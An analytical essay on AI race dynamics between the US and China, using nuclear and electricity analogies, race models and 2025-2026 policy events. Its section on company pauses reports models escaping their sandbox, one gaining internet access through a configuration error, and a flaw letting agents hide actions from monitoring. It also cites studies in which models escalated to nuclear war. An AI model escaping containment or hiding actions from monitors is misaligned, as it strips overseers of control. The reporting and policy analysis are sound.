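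In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote several others who reason this way, but disagree with them. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). Rendall et al. use this term for AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to compete fiercely to stay ahead. President Trump's version is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

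Destructive power plays little part in this argument. Amodei referred to AI's "economic and military value", which is much closer to usefulness than to destructive power. The many states that declined to build very destructive weapons are therefore weaker evidence against his argument than against the claim that destructive power is enough to make rival systems adopt a weapon.

The argument also depends on what "adopt" means. An army that uses AI to schedule repairs has adopted it, but so has a state that tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Every government will probably want AI for tasks like scheduling repairs, but that doesn't mean every government will want superintelligence. Similarly, the superpowers wanted hydrogen bombs but did not deploy 100-megaton ones.

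### Profit as the source of the pressure

Critics of the AI industry often attribute the pressure to capitalism instead, and like to cite the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who appeared on the *Ezra Klein Show* (Locus, *Blinks*, March 2021). Klein asked him whether we should fear superintelligent AI that copies itself. According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang replied that people who fear technology are mostly worried about "how capitalism will use technology against us". He added that technology and capitalism are so intertwined that they are hard to tell apart.

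Chiang was talking about people's fears of technology in general. He did not claim that only capitalist countries would build AI. His remark explains why AI is developing so quickly only if we also assume that companies build it because it is profitable, and that they would do so even without a foreign rival.

Amodei's own essay supports that addition. He wrote that AI could bring in trillions of dollars a year, and that even the simplest safety measures therefore struggle to win political support. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called this his bleakest passage. He also observed that AI data centres already account for a substantial part of American economic growth, which ties the government's interests to those of the companies. Amodei has an interest in the question too, since his company sells AI and benefits from the belief that nobody can stop it. But he has lobbied for regulation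 and limits on chip exports, and by his account American policymakers have largely rejected both.

American policy on chips is further evidence that profit matters. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Supporters argue that the sales keep China dependent on American technology. Still, a government that expected the loser of an AI race to be at the winner's mercy would probably not let companies sell its rival the chips.

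Comparing the United States with China shows very little about how much capitalism contributes, because China also has large private technology firms that compete for customers. If both countries adopt advanced AI, that will show that one-party rule doesn't prevent it. The Soviet Union provides better evidence because it had no private arms makers. It still built nuclear weapons, so rivalry alone can create a strong demand for a technology. But it fell far behind in computers, which it also wanted. Without private firms and profit, AI would probably develop more slowly, though governments might want it just as much.

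What a government can do about AI depends partly on whether profit or international rivalry drives its development more. The government can tax its own companies and restrict what they build. If they mainly compete with one another for customers, a law that binds them all could slow them down without putting any of them at a disadvantage. But the same law might let a foreign rival take the lead if one is close behind.

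### How AI differs from the bomb

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. These works usually justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could do harm on a global scale. They also describe large differences. AI is software, which is hard to monitor, and private companies lead its development. It is also changing very fast, and no event like Hiroshima has produced wide agreement about its dangers.

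Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful despite these differences. Nuclear history provides ideas such as deterrence and examples of failed policies to avoid, and it makes bold proposals such as international control easier to take seriously. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't support the prediction that rivals will adopt AI as they adopted the bomb. The analogy would support that prediction only if AI shared whatever made states want the bomb. Hatz included only works that draw nuclear lessons for AI, so her sample leaves out scholars who saw no point in drawing them.

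The most important difference for adoption is that AI is useful in peacetime. In the earlier two-state game, both states could settle on refraining when being the only state with the weapon was worth only 1 (v = 1) and building it cost 2 (c = 2). Suppose AI also brings a civilian benefit of 3, whether or not the rival has it. A sole builder now gains 2 instead of losing 1. If the rival also builds, a state gets 0 by building and −8 by refraining. Building is therefore better whatever the rival does, and it would yield a net gain of 1 even if there were no rival.

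Trade also gives leaders different incentives over AI than over nuclear weapons. In Solingen's theory, leaders who depend on foreign trade and investment avoid nuclear weapons because they would lose both by pursuing them. The same leaders have good commercial reasons to adopt AI. Her theory would therefore predict restraint over AI only if other countries punished some or all uses of it, as they punish secret nuclear programmes.

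Because private companies build AI, a government also has to do more to refuse it. Sweden could forgo nuclear weapons by not paying for them, but a government that wants to forgo the most advanced AI has to forbid companies from building something their investors and customers want.

Finally, AI is easier to copy than a nuclear bomb. A spy who stole a bomb's design still needed plutonium, but someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, has the finished product. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concluded that key ideas about AI would leak even under similar security, leaving rivals close behind. Easy copying makes a lead less valuable. It also weakens the claim that a country that abstains will be exposed, because that country may be able to catch up quickly.

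Copying is limited, however, because running powerful models on a large scale takes advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Several writers in Hatz's review therefore treat chips as the nearest equivalent of uranium and plutonium, though chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect. Mauricio Baker, who studied how countries verified nuclear treaties, thinks an AI treaty might be no harder to verify than a nuclear one if inspectors concentrated on chips.

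### Electricity as a better comparison

Electricity may be a better guide than nuclear weapons to how AI will spread. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) classify both electricity and AI as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, find uses in a wide range of industries, and need changes in related technologies to have their full effect. They argue that such technologies change armies in many small ways over decades, by making the whole economy more productive as well as by improving equipment. In an earlier version of the article, Ding and Dafoe (2021) noted that nuclear weapons did not substantially improve the industries of the countries that built them.

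People who tried to predict electric warfare mostly imagined terrible weapons. In 1911 an American magazine described a war in 1950 in which invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores without warning. In practice, militaries used electricity for searchlights, telephones, radio, and instruments for aiming and firing guns. Electricity also made mass production possible, which mattered greatly in both world wars.

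The changes took a long time. American factories did not electrify widely until the 1920s, about forty years after the main inventions. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another fifteen years to adopt it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Admirals similarly resisted aircraft carriers, which they saw as a threat to the battleship. Submarines, which are not a general-purpose technology, spread much faster. The first modern one entered service in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets of them.

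Ding and Dafoe use Britain and Russia to test whether an army can electrify without a strong civilian industry behind it. The Russian army sponsored research, trained scientists and subsidised electrical firms, but the country still depended on foreign suppliers for important parts. In August 1914 the Germans destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg, helped by being able to read Russian radio messages. One of the two main Russian armies there had only 25 telephones. Yet Russia nearly kept up in submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, and its best were as good as foreign ones. General backwardness cannot easily explain the difference, since the government and navy were the same. Submarines needed only a small group of skilled people, while electrification needed them throughout the economy.

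If AI follows the same pattern, a country's economic system may matter more for AI than it did for the bomb. The Soviet experience with computers suggests the same. Horowitz has suggested that because companies lead AI development, AI could spread quickly between armies and narrow the gaps in their power. Ding and Dafoe expect countries with strong civilian AI industries to benefit most, which could widen the gaps. Both could be partly right, since an army can copy a model quickly but may take decades to learn to use it well.

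Their timetable is much less certain. They calculate that AI's full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s and assuming that AI takes as long as electricity did. This estimate rests on one historical case, and they acknowledge that AI differs from electricity in important ways, including its ability to act on its own. Unlike electric motors, which could not redesign factories, AI already does much of the programming in AI development. If it can also help armies reorganise and write the software they need, the delay could be much shorter.

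A slow transformation would weaken the case for haste. If the benefits of AI accumulate over decades, a government loses little by delaying one application for a year to test it. But neglecting its AI industry for twenty years could leave it in serious trouble, as Russia was in 1914.

### Models of an AI race

Models of an AI race usually assume the opposite, that whoever finishes first gains a decisive advantage. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the team's level of care.

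A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each does best by choosing

care = m ÷ (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

Here n is the number of teams, and skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and m. If there are two teams and m and e are both 1, each team chooses a care level of 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. If enmity, e, falls to 0.5, both teams take full care and the risk disappears. With four teams and e = 1, care falls to 0.25 and the risk rises to 75 per cent.

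If everyone knows how skilled every team is, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows:

care = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

If the leading team took any more care, it would be worthwhile for the second team to skip precautions and overtake it. With two teams, m = 1 and e = 1, the average lead is one third, so the average risk of disaster is about 67 per cent. This is higher than when the teams knew nothing, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes very little care.

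In this model, political systems can matter through enmity. A democratic government that thinks a communist victory would be as bad as a disaster will accept more risk than one that would only dislike coming second, and so will a communist government that thinks the same of a democratic victory. Two systems that fear each other may therefore build AI more recklessly, even if neither especially wants it.

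Aschenbrenner used a similar idea to argue for racing. He thought a healthy American lead would allow time to make AI safe. Amodei's plan also depends on a lead, which he hoped to create by denying chips to authoritarian states for a few years. In the model, too, a large lead is safer than a small one. But the model takes the teams' skills as given, so it can't show whether a government that tries to build a lead will get one or just make its rival try harder.

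Stafford and colleagues (2022) combined features of nuclear arms races and patent races. According to Hatz, they found that closely matched rivals are particularly dangerous, and that spending on safety can increase the overall risk. If a system seems safer, a competitor has less reason to wait and may release it too early.

### When building endangers everyone

The original two-state game used v = 6 for the gain from having the weapon alone, L = 8 for the loss when only the rival has it, c = 2 for the cost of building, and r = 1 for the further harm to each state if both build. The game can also include the danger that AI poses to everyone, as an expected loss k that falls on both states if either builds. This loss could come from an AI that escapes control and does damage everywhere. A 5 per cent chance of a disaster that each state values at −100 would make k equal to 5.

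| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State refrains | 0 | −8 − k |
| State builds | 4 − k | −3 − k |

If the rival refrains, building is worse than refraining when k is greater than 4. If the rival builds, the state suffers k whatever it does, so building is still better by 5. The uncontrollable germ weapon considered earlier was different because a state could avoid much of the harm by refraining, whereas a country that refrains from building AI is still exposed to its rival's accidents.

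When k is greater than 4, the two states no longer face a Prisoner's Dilemma. They face a problem of mutual assurance, in which each would be happy to refrain if it could be confident that the other would too. How confident it has to be depends on k. Building has the higher expected value when the chance that the rival is building is greater than

(k − 4) ÷ (k + 1)

This is about 29 per cent for k = 6, 55 per cent for k = 10, and 76 per cent for k = 20. A larger shared danger makes restraint easier to sustain, but restraint is never the best reply to a rival that is certain to build.

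Amodei's objection that nobody could enforce an agreement is less serious in this situation. A state that believed in the danger would not want to cheat on a rival that kept its word, because cheating would bring the danger on itself. It would still need evidence that the rival was keeping its word, and both governments would have to agree that the danger was large, since a less worried government can lead both to build. If one thinks k is 10 and the other thinks it is 1, the second will build whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it will build too, because it gets −13 by building and −18 by refraining.

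The game also shows how safety research could backfire, as Stafford and colleagues describe. If k is 6 and the states trust each other, both refrain and get 0. If researchers halve the danger, so that k is 3, building becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, so both states build and each gets −6. But if they were going to build anyway, the research improves each state's result from −9 to −6. Whether safety research helps therefore depends on how likely the states were to refrain without it.

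Two of the game's assumptions matter a great deal. The first is that the danger is equally large whether one state builds or both do. If two builders rush each other into taking less care, the second builder adds to the danger, and once it adds more than 5, a state does better to refrain even if its rival builds. The second assumption is that a state without advanced AI loses heavily to one that has it. If its nuclear weapons still protected it, so that L was 2 instead of 8, refraining would be better by 1 against a rival that builds. Oppenheimer's committee argued similarly in 1949 that American atomic bombs would be a sufficient answer to a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

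### The case against racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers: China might win, the competition might start a war, and humans might lose control of AI. They consider loss of control the gravest danger and the only one without precedent in past arms races.

Rendall and colleagues think AI could make war more likely because AI capability is harder to measure than missile silos, which satellites can count. Two governments might therefore both believe they were ahead. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead might attack the rival's data centres first. Taiwan could also be a source of conflict, because China claims it and many of the world's advanced chips are made there. Rendall and colleagues also see reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and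 the United States and China would each be attacking a nuclear power.

Analysts disagree about whether superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. Some fear it could find hidden submarines or build a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. If he is right, L is much smaller than advocates of racing suppose, and any country with a secure nuclear force could abstain without becoming helpless.

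On the danger of losing control, Rendall and colleagues point out that developers often can't tell why an AI system behaves as it does. A system that behaves well in training may behave differently once people rely on it. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year and found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. Given this uncertainty, officials who want to build AI can easily persuade themselves that k is small.

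A race would add to this danger by leaving less time for safety research and encouraging secrecy. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States share what it learns about safety, as it did with the Soviet Union on devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits when its rival loses control of an AI. The proposal is sensible, but it would do more good if governments also discussed when not to build, because greater safety can encourage haste.

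### Objections to the word "race"

Most scholars in Hatz's review think "arms race" is the wrong term for competition in AI as a whole, because AI has so many uses besides weapons. They accept that there could be an arms race in its military applications. "Race" is also misleading if it implies a finish line. Electrification had none, and countries that began late could still benefit from it. But "race" would be fairly accurate if the first superintelligence gave its owner lasting control over everyone else.

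Others object that only one side may be racing. Rendall and colleagues note that competition in AI does not yet involve as much secrecy or as strict technology controls as the bomb did. They add that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concludes that the story of such a Chinese effort is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from it.

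Public behaviour is limited evidence about a secretive government, as the Soviet germ programme showed. But governments can also overestimate a rival, as the Americans did with the German atomic project.

Talk of a race can also help to start one. In the game with k = 6, a government that sees a 20 per cent chance of a rival programme does better not to build. If lobbyists and speeches persuade it that the chance is 50 per cent, it does better to build, even though its rival has done nothing new. The rival can then cite a real programme as its reason for building.

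## How states and firms are adopting AI in 2025 and 2026

### Government plans and military purchases

The American and Chinese governments announced similar ambitions for AI within five weeks of each other in 2025. In July the Trump administration promised companies lighter regulation and faster permits for data centres in "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". In August China's State Council issued guidelines for an "AI Plus" initiative, with an economy-wide target of more than 70 per cent uptake for AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2027. The two approaches differed much as one would expect from the two systems, but both governments left most of the work on the best models to private firms, and neither proposed to do without advanced AI.

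The American armed forces buy AI from companies that also sell it to the public. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It is also trying to connect sensors and commanders across all its services, using software that sorts incoming information so that officers can decide faster. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that these plans include the command of nuclear weapons. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon find a way to measure the programme's progress and share what its services had learned. Buying the software was evidently easier than reorganising around it, as Ding and Dafoe would expect from the history of electricity.

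China's 2019 defence white paper announced that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and its army has since treated AI as the next stage of modernisation. The army publishes very little about what it buys, so outsiders can compare the two armies' stated aims, but not their spending or how well their systems work.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Experiments with language models give armies a selfish reason to keep people involved. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, who had five models play the military and foreign policy leaders of rival nations. All five escalated the conflict, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues found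 similar behaviour in twelve newer models in 2025, and better reasoning did not prevent it. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and models may not behave in a real war as they do in a simulation. Still, a system that might start an unwanted war has limited military use, however powerful it is.

### Chips and the American lead

Export controls are the clearest sign that Washington treats AI as a source of national power. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Commerce Department had just tightened the rules to stop Chinese firms from using better chips in data centres outside China. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need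 a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Yet Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits, and he told journalists it was unwise to insult China just before a visit. He also suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist. Bessent complained about the Commerce Department's delays in restricting exports. Like the earlier decision to allow H200 sales, this hesitation suggests that rivalry alone doesn't determine American policy, since Trump also wanted China to buy more from American farmers and Nvidia wanted customers.

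China has been hesitant too. Bessent said it had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". If he is right about the reason, China is doing without better foreign chips to avoid depending on a rival. Engels saw the same danger of dependence when Russia and Turkey bought ironclads from English yards. Rivalry can therefore slow the adoption of a technology, at least until a country can make it at home.

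The gap between American and Chinese models is separate from the gap in chips, and politicians' statements are poor evidence of its size. Trump calls the United States the world leader. Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using. Both could be right, because a model can trail the best and still be good enough for a cyberattack. Even a large American lead would therefore leave Washington under pressure, and a smaller lead would probably increase that pressure.

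Xi's support for open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, suits a country that is behind. In July he urged other countries to use it and said that its development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He later proposed an open-source community for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A country that trails can gain users and influence by giving models away, while the leader would lose part of its advantage by doing the same. China's openness may result more from its place in the competition than from its political system, which favours secrecy in other fields.

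### Pressure and pauses at the companies

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that, under its revised Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader similarly takes only as much care as its lead allows. The change is good evidence of competitive pressure because Anthropic had made caution part of its reputation and could expect criticism for retreating from it.

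The same companies also paused some of their work that year. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers run a model. In September another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused again.

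| Step | How long it lasted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training of models meant for release (announced 18 August) | Two weeks, though its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August | It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| Anthropic paused its riskier training environments (disclosed 31 August) | Several weeks | It had a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, on the market by November |
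| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models (20 September) | 11 days | It resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September) | Until a successor was ready | It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

The two companies took all four steps without waiting for a competitor to promise the same, and no law required them to act. The steps show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks without losing its place among the leaders. But OpenAI stopped when its models were hard to control, fixed what it could and then carried on, without ever deciding to give up the technology.

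OpenAI used the September pause to improve its security. It directed teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

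Competition for customers continued throughout. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models when it launched GPT-6 Astra between its two pauses. InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) describes the November launch in similar terms. On a test of AI agents, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 per cent at a twentieth of the cost. OpenAI released it within about two months of shelving another model over safety. It was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, and it reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters in response.

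Some people in the industry wanted a slowdown that did not depend on one company acting alone. Employees wrote a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and on 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever other companies did, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. A company can admit evaluators on its own, but the other two proposals depend on competitors and governments.

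On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it. Its measures concern how carefully a company checks its work and do not limit what it may build. Trump had ruled out such a limit days before, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that his government would oppose any global regulation that might "control or stifle" AI.

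### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in what they call the talks. The White House uses "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and China's State Council uses "AI Dialogue". Before the November meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also told his audience to have no illusions about how far the two countries' interests differ.

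After the Shenzhen meeting he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so this would be a much broader promise.

Its scope is unclear, however. In the same interview Bessent referred both to "any military decisions" and to "major" military actions and operations. A single drone choosing a target would fall under the first description but probably not the second. China's official news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more generally that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That could mean the same as what Bessent described, or it could commit China to nothing in particular.

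Even so, the United States and China have gone further than the American and Soviet governments did at the start of the nuclear age. Holloway found no substantive discussion of the bomb between those governments for almost a year after Hiroshima. The United States and China are talking while AI is still changing quickly, though so far they have agreed only on ways to exchange information and a loosely worded promise, without limiting either country's models.

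### Autonomous weapons in current wars

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human control. Armies have had partly automated weapons for decades, but recent wars have given them strong reasons to automate more. Operators usually steer drones by radio, and an enemy can jam the signal. A drone that can find its own target keeps working when its operator loses contact.

*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) lists Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and civil wars in Africa among the conflicts in which such weapons, particularly drones, are spreading. Russia has reportedly used fully autonomous drones against Ukraine, and Ukraine's arms industry is trying to develop swarms of them, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'*. The two countries have very different governments but face the same jamming, and each can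 study the weapons the other sends across the front line. North Korea, a planned economy, announced an AI-enabled torpedo in November, though nobody outside the country seems to have tested the claim.

These reports may make adoption look more complete than it is, because journalists and officials often use "autonomous weapons" for any drone with some AI in it. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that activists, who have no motive to play the problem down, say armed drones have struck independently in some cases but armies have not deployed them widely. In the terms used for other weapons, several armies have adopted drones with AI, while most are still exploring or pursuing fully autonomous ones.

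Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars serve as testing grounds. A weapon's success there can persuade larger powers to buy it, much as Prussia's victories persuaded other armies to buy breech-loading rifles. They describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. Militaries have many wars to learn from, since researchers counted 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since their records began in 1946.

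Groups without state backing have also adopted drones. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Kempkey and colleagues stress that the cartels learned human skill rather than AI from wars elsewhere. The figures still illustrate how fast a weapon can spread when it is cheap and needs little reorganisation. They provide almost no evidence about destructive power, since a small drone usually carries less explosive than an artillery shell.

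War could also lead armies to deploy AI before they have made it safe. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that commanders may do this when they are short of time and soldiers. They call this plausible but highly conditional, because armies also value weapons that behave predictably. Which motive is stronger will probably depend on how badly the war is going, as it did when Syria's government used gas.

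### How states voted on autonomous weapons

On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The table lists all five opponents and the three abstaining states that news agencies named.

| Vote | State | Political-economic system |
|---|---|---|
| Against | United States | Democracy, market economy |
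| Against | Israel | Democracy, market economy |
| Against | Russia | Authoritarian presidency, market economy with large state firms |
| Against | Belarus | Personalist dictatorship, largely state-owned economy |
| Against | North Korea | Communist family dictatorship, planned economy |
| Abstained | China | Communist one-party state with large private firms |
| Abstained | Iran | Clerical rule, mixed economy |
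| Abstained | Saudi Arabia | Absolute monarchy, oil-based market economy |

The five states that opposed the resolution cover almost the whole range of political and economic systems, and the 163 supporters include democracies and dictatorships, so neither regime type nor economic system predicts who opposed it. Military position is a better predictor, because the United States, Russia and Israel all make advanced weapons and expect to gain from them. Belarus depends on Russia for its security and may simply have voted the same way.

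Military position doesn't explain every case either. France is a nuclear power with a large arms industry, yet it joined 49 other countries in calling human control over the use of force "urgent", according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. China favours binding rules "when conditions are ripe", which lets it appear more moderate than Washington while it develops the weapons. A state's vote in favour is weak evidence of restraint if it could not build such weapons anyway or expects others to block the treaty.

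The talks in Geneva three weeks later were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision the majority supports. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had already agreed in September on a text defining these weapons. Most of the states in Geneva wanted to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028, but the United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding one.

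*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how states removed wording from the proposal. Løvold campaigns for a treaty, so he is not neutral, but he followed the drafting closely. By Thursday evening, the proposal's key words were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording that someone objects to. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. both phrases were gone, after Russia reportedly objected to them, and states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years.

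The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Experience with chemical weapons supports both reactions. The 1899 ban on asphyxiating shells helped create a taboo, but it came before anyone had developed the shells. The states in Geneva, by contrast, were discussing weapons that some of them already use.

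### Checking a promise about software

A state that keeps its promises would still want to know whether its rival does. Nuclear inspectors could check this by measuring something physical, such as the neutrons that distinguished a banned missile from a permitted one under the INF Treaty. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent. Experts do not yet agree on a conclusive method for working out what a neural network is doing from its internal structure.

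They add, following Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, that AI may change a lot before diplomats finish negotiating, and that the companies developing it have their own interests. Inspectors would therefore need access to private firms as well as armies. Even when a company invites outsiders in, their inspection may be incomplete. METR and Redwood, for example, could not confirm OpenAI's repairs.

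A promise to keep humans involved is particularly hard to check. A drone that waits for an operator's approval looks exactly like one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. Coe and Vaynman's condition for an agreement without inspectors shows why this matters. With the values used earlier (savings of 2, a gain from cheating of 8, a cost of 0.2 and a weight of 0.9 on the future), an agreement fails if secret cheating has more than about a 28 per cent chance of succeeding in each period. Beyond that point, even certain detection of unfinished attempts isn't enough to deter a cheat. If a software update makes success practically certain, the condition becomes

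gain from cheating ≤ savings + (cost ÷ weight on the future) = 2 + (0.2 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 2.2

Such a promise can therefore last only if breaking it brings little benefit. That is probably true of nuclear launches, since neither government gains much by letting software start a nuclear war. It is much less true of drones on a battlefield full of jammers, where a drone may work only if it doesn't need an operator. This could explain why Trump and Xi easily agreed about "major" operations in the same week that the United States resisted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

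Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal arms control and recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness rather than limits. The US-China incident channel is one example. Neither government has announced limits on chips or data centres, which would be easier to inspect.

### Competition between firms and between states

Competing firms lead AI development in both the United States and China, and each country regards the other as its main rival, so comparing their conduct can't separate the effect of capitalism from that of rivalry between states. Their conduct does show that companies and government officials respond to different competitors. OpenAI measures its new models against Anthropic's, and Anthropic tied its willingness to pause to its lead over other companies. Trump and Bessent talk about China. This suggests that commercial competition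 sets much of the daily pace, while rivalry with China discourages the government from slowing every company at once. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He may have other reasons, since the industry also brings investment and growth, and he might oppose regulation even if China had no AI companies.

Separating the effects of rivalry and profit would require one to change while the other stayed the same. If Washington and Beijing reached a settlement they both trusted and the companies kept racing, profit would be the better explanation. Rivalry would be the better explanation if a law removed the commercial advantage of moving fast and the government then repealed it for fear of China. Neither has happened. North Korea comes closest to a case of rivalry without private AI companies, and its torpedo suggests that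 a planned economy will seek military AI too. But an unverified weapon from a small and secretive country does not show how quickly a large planned economy would have developed the most advanced models.
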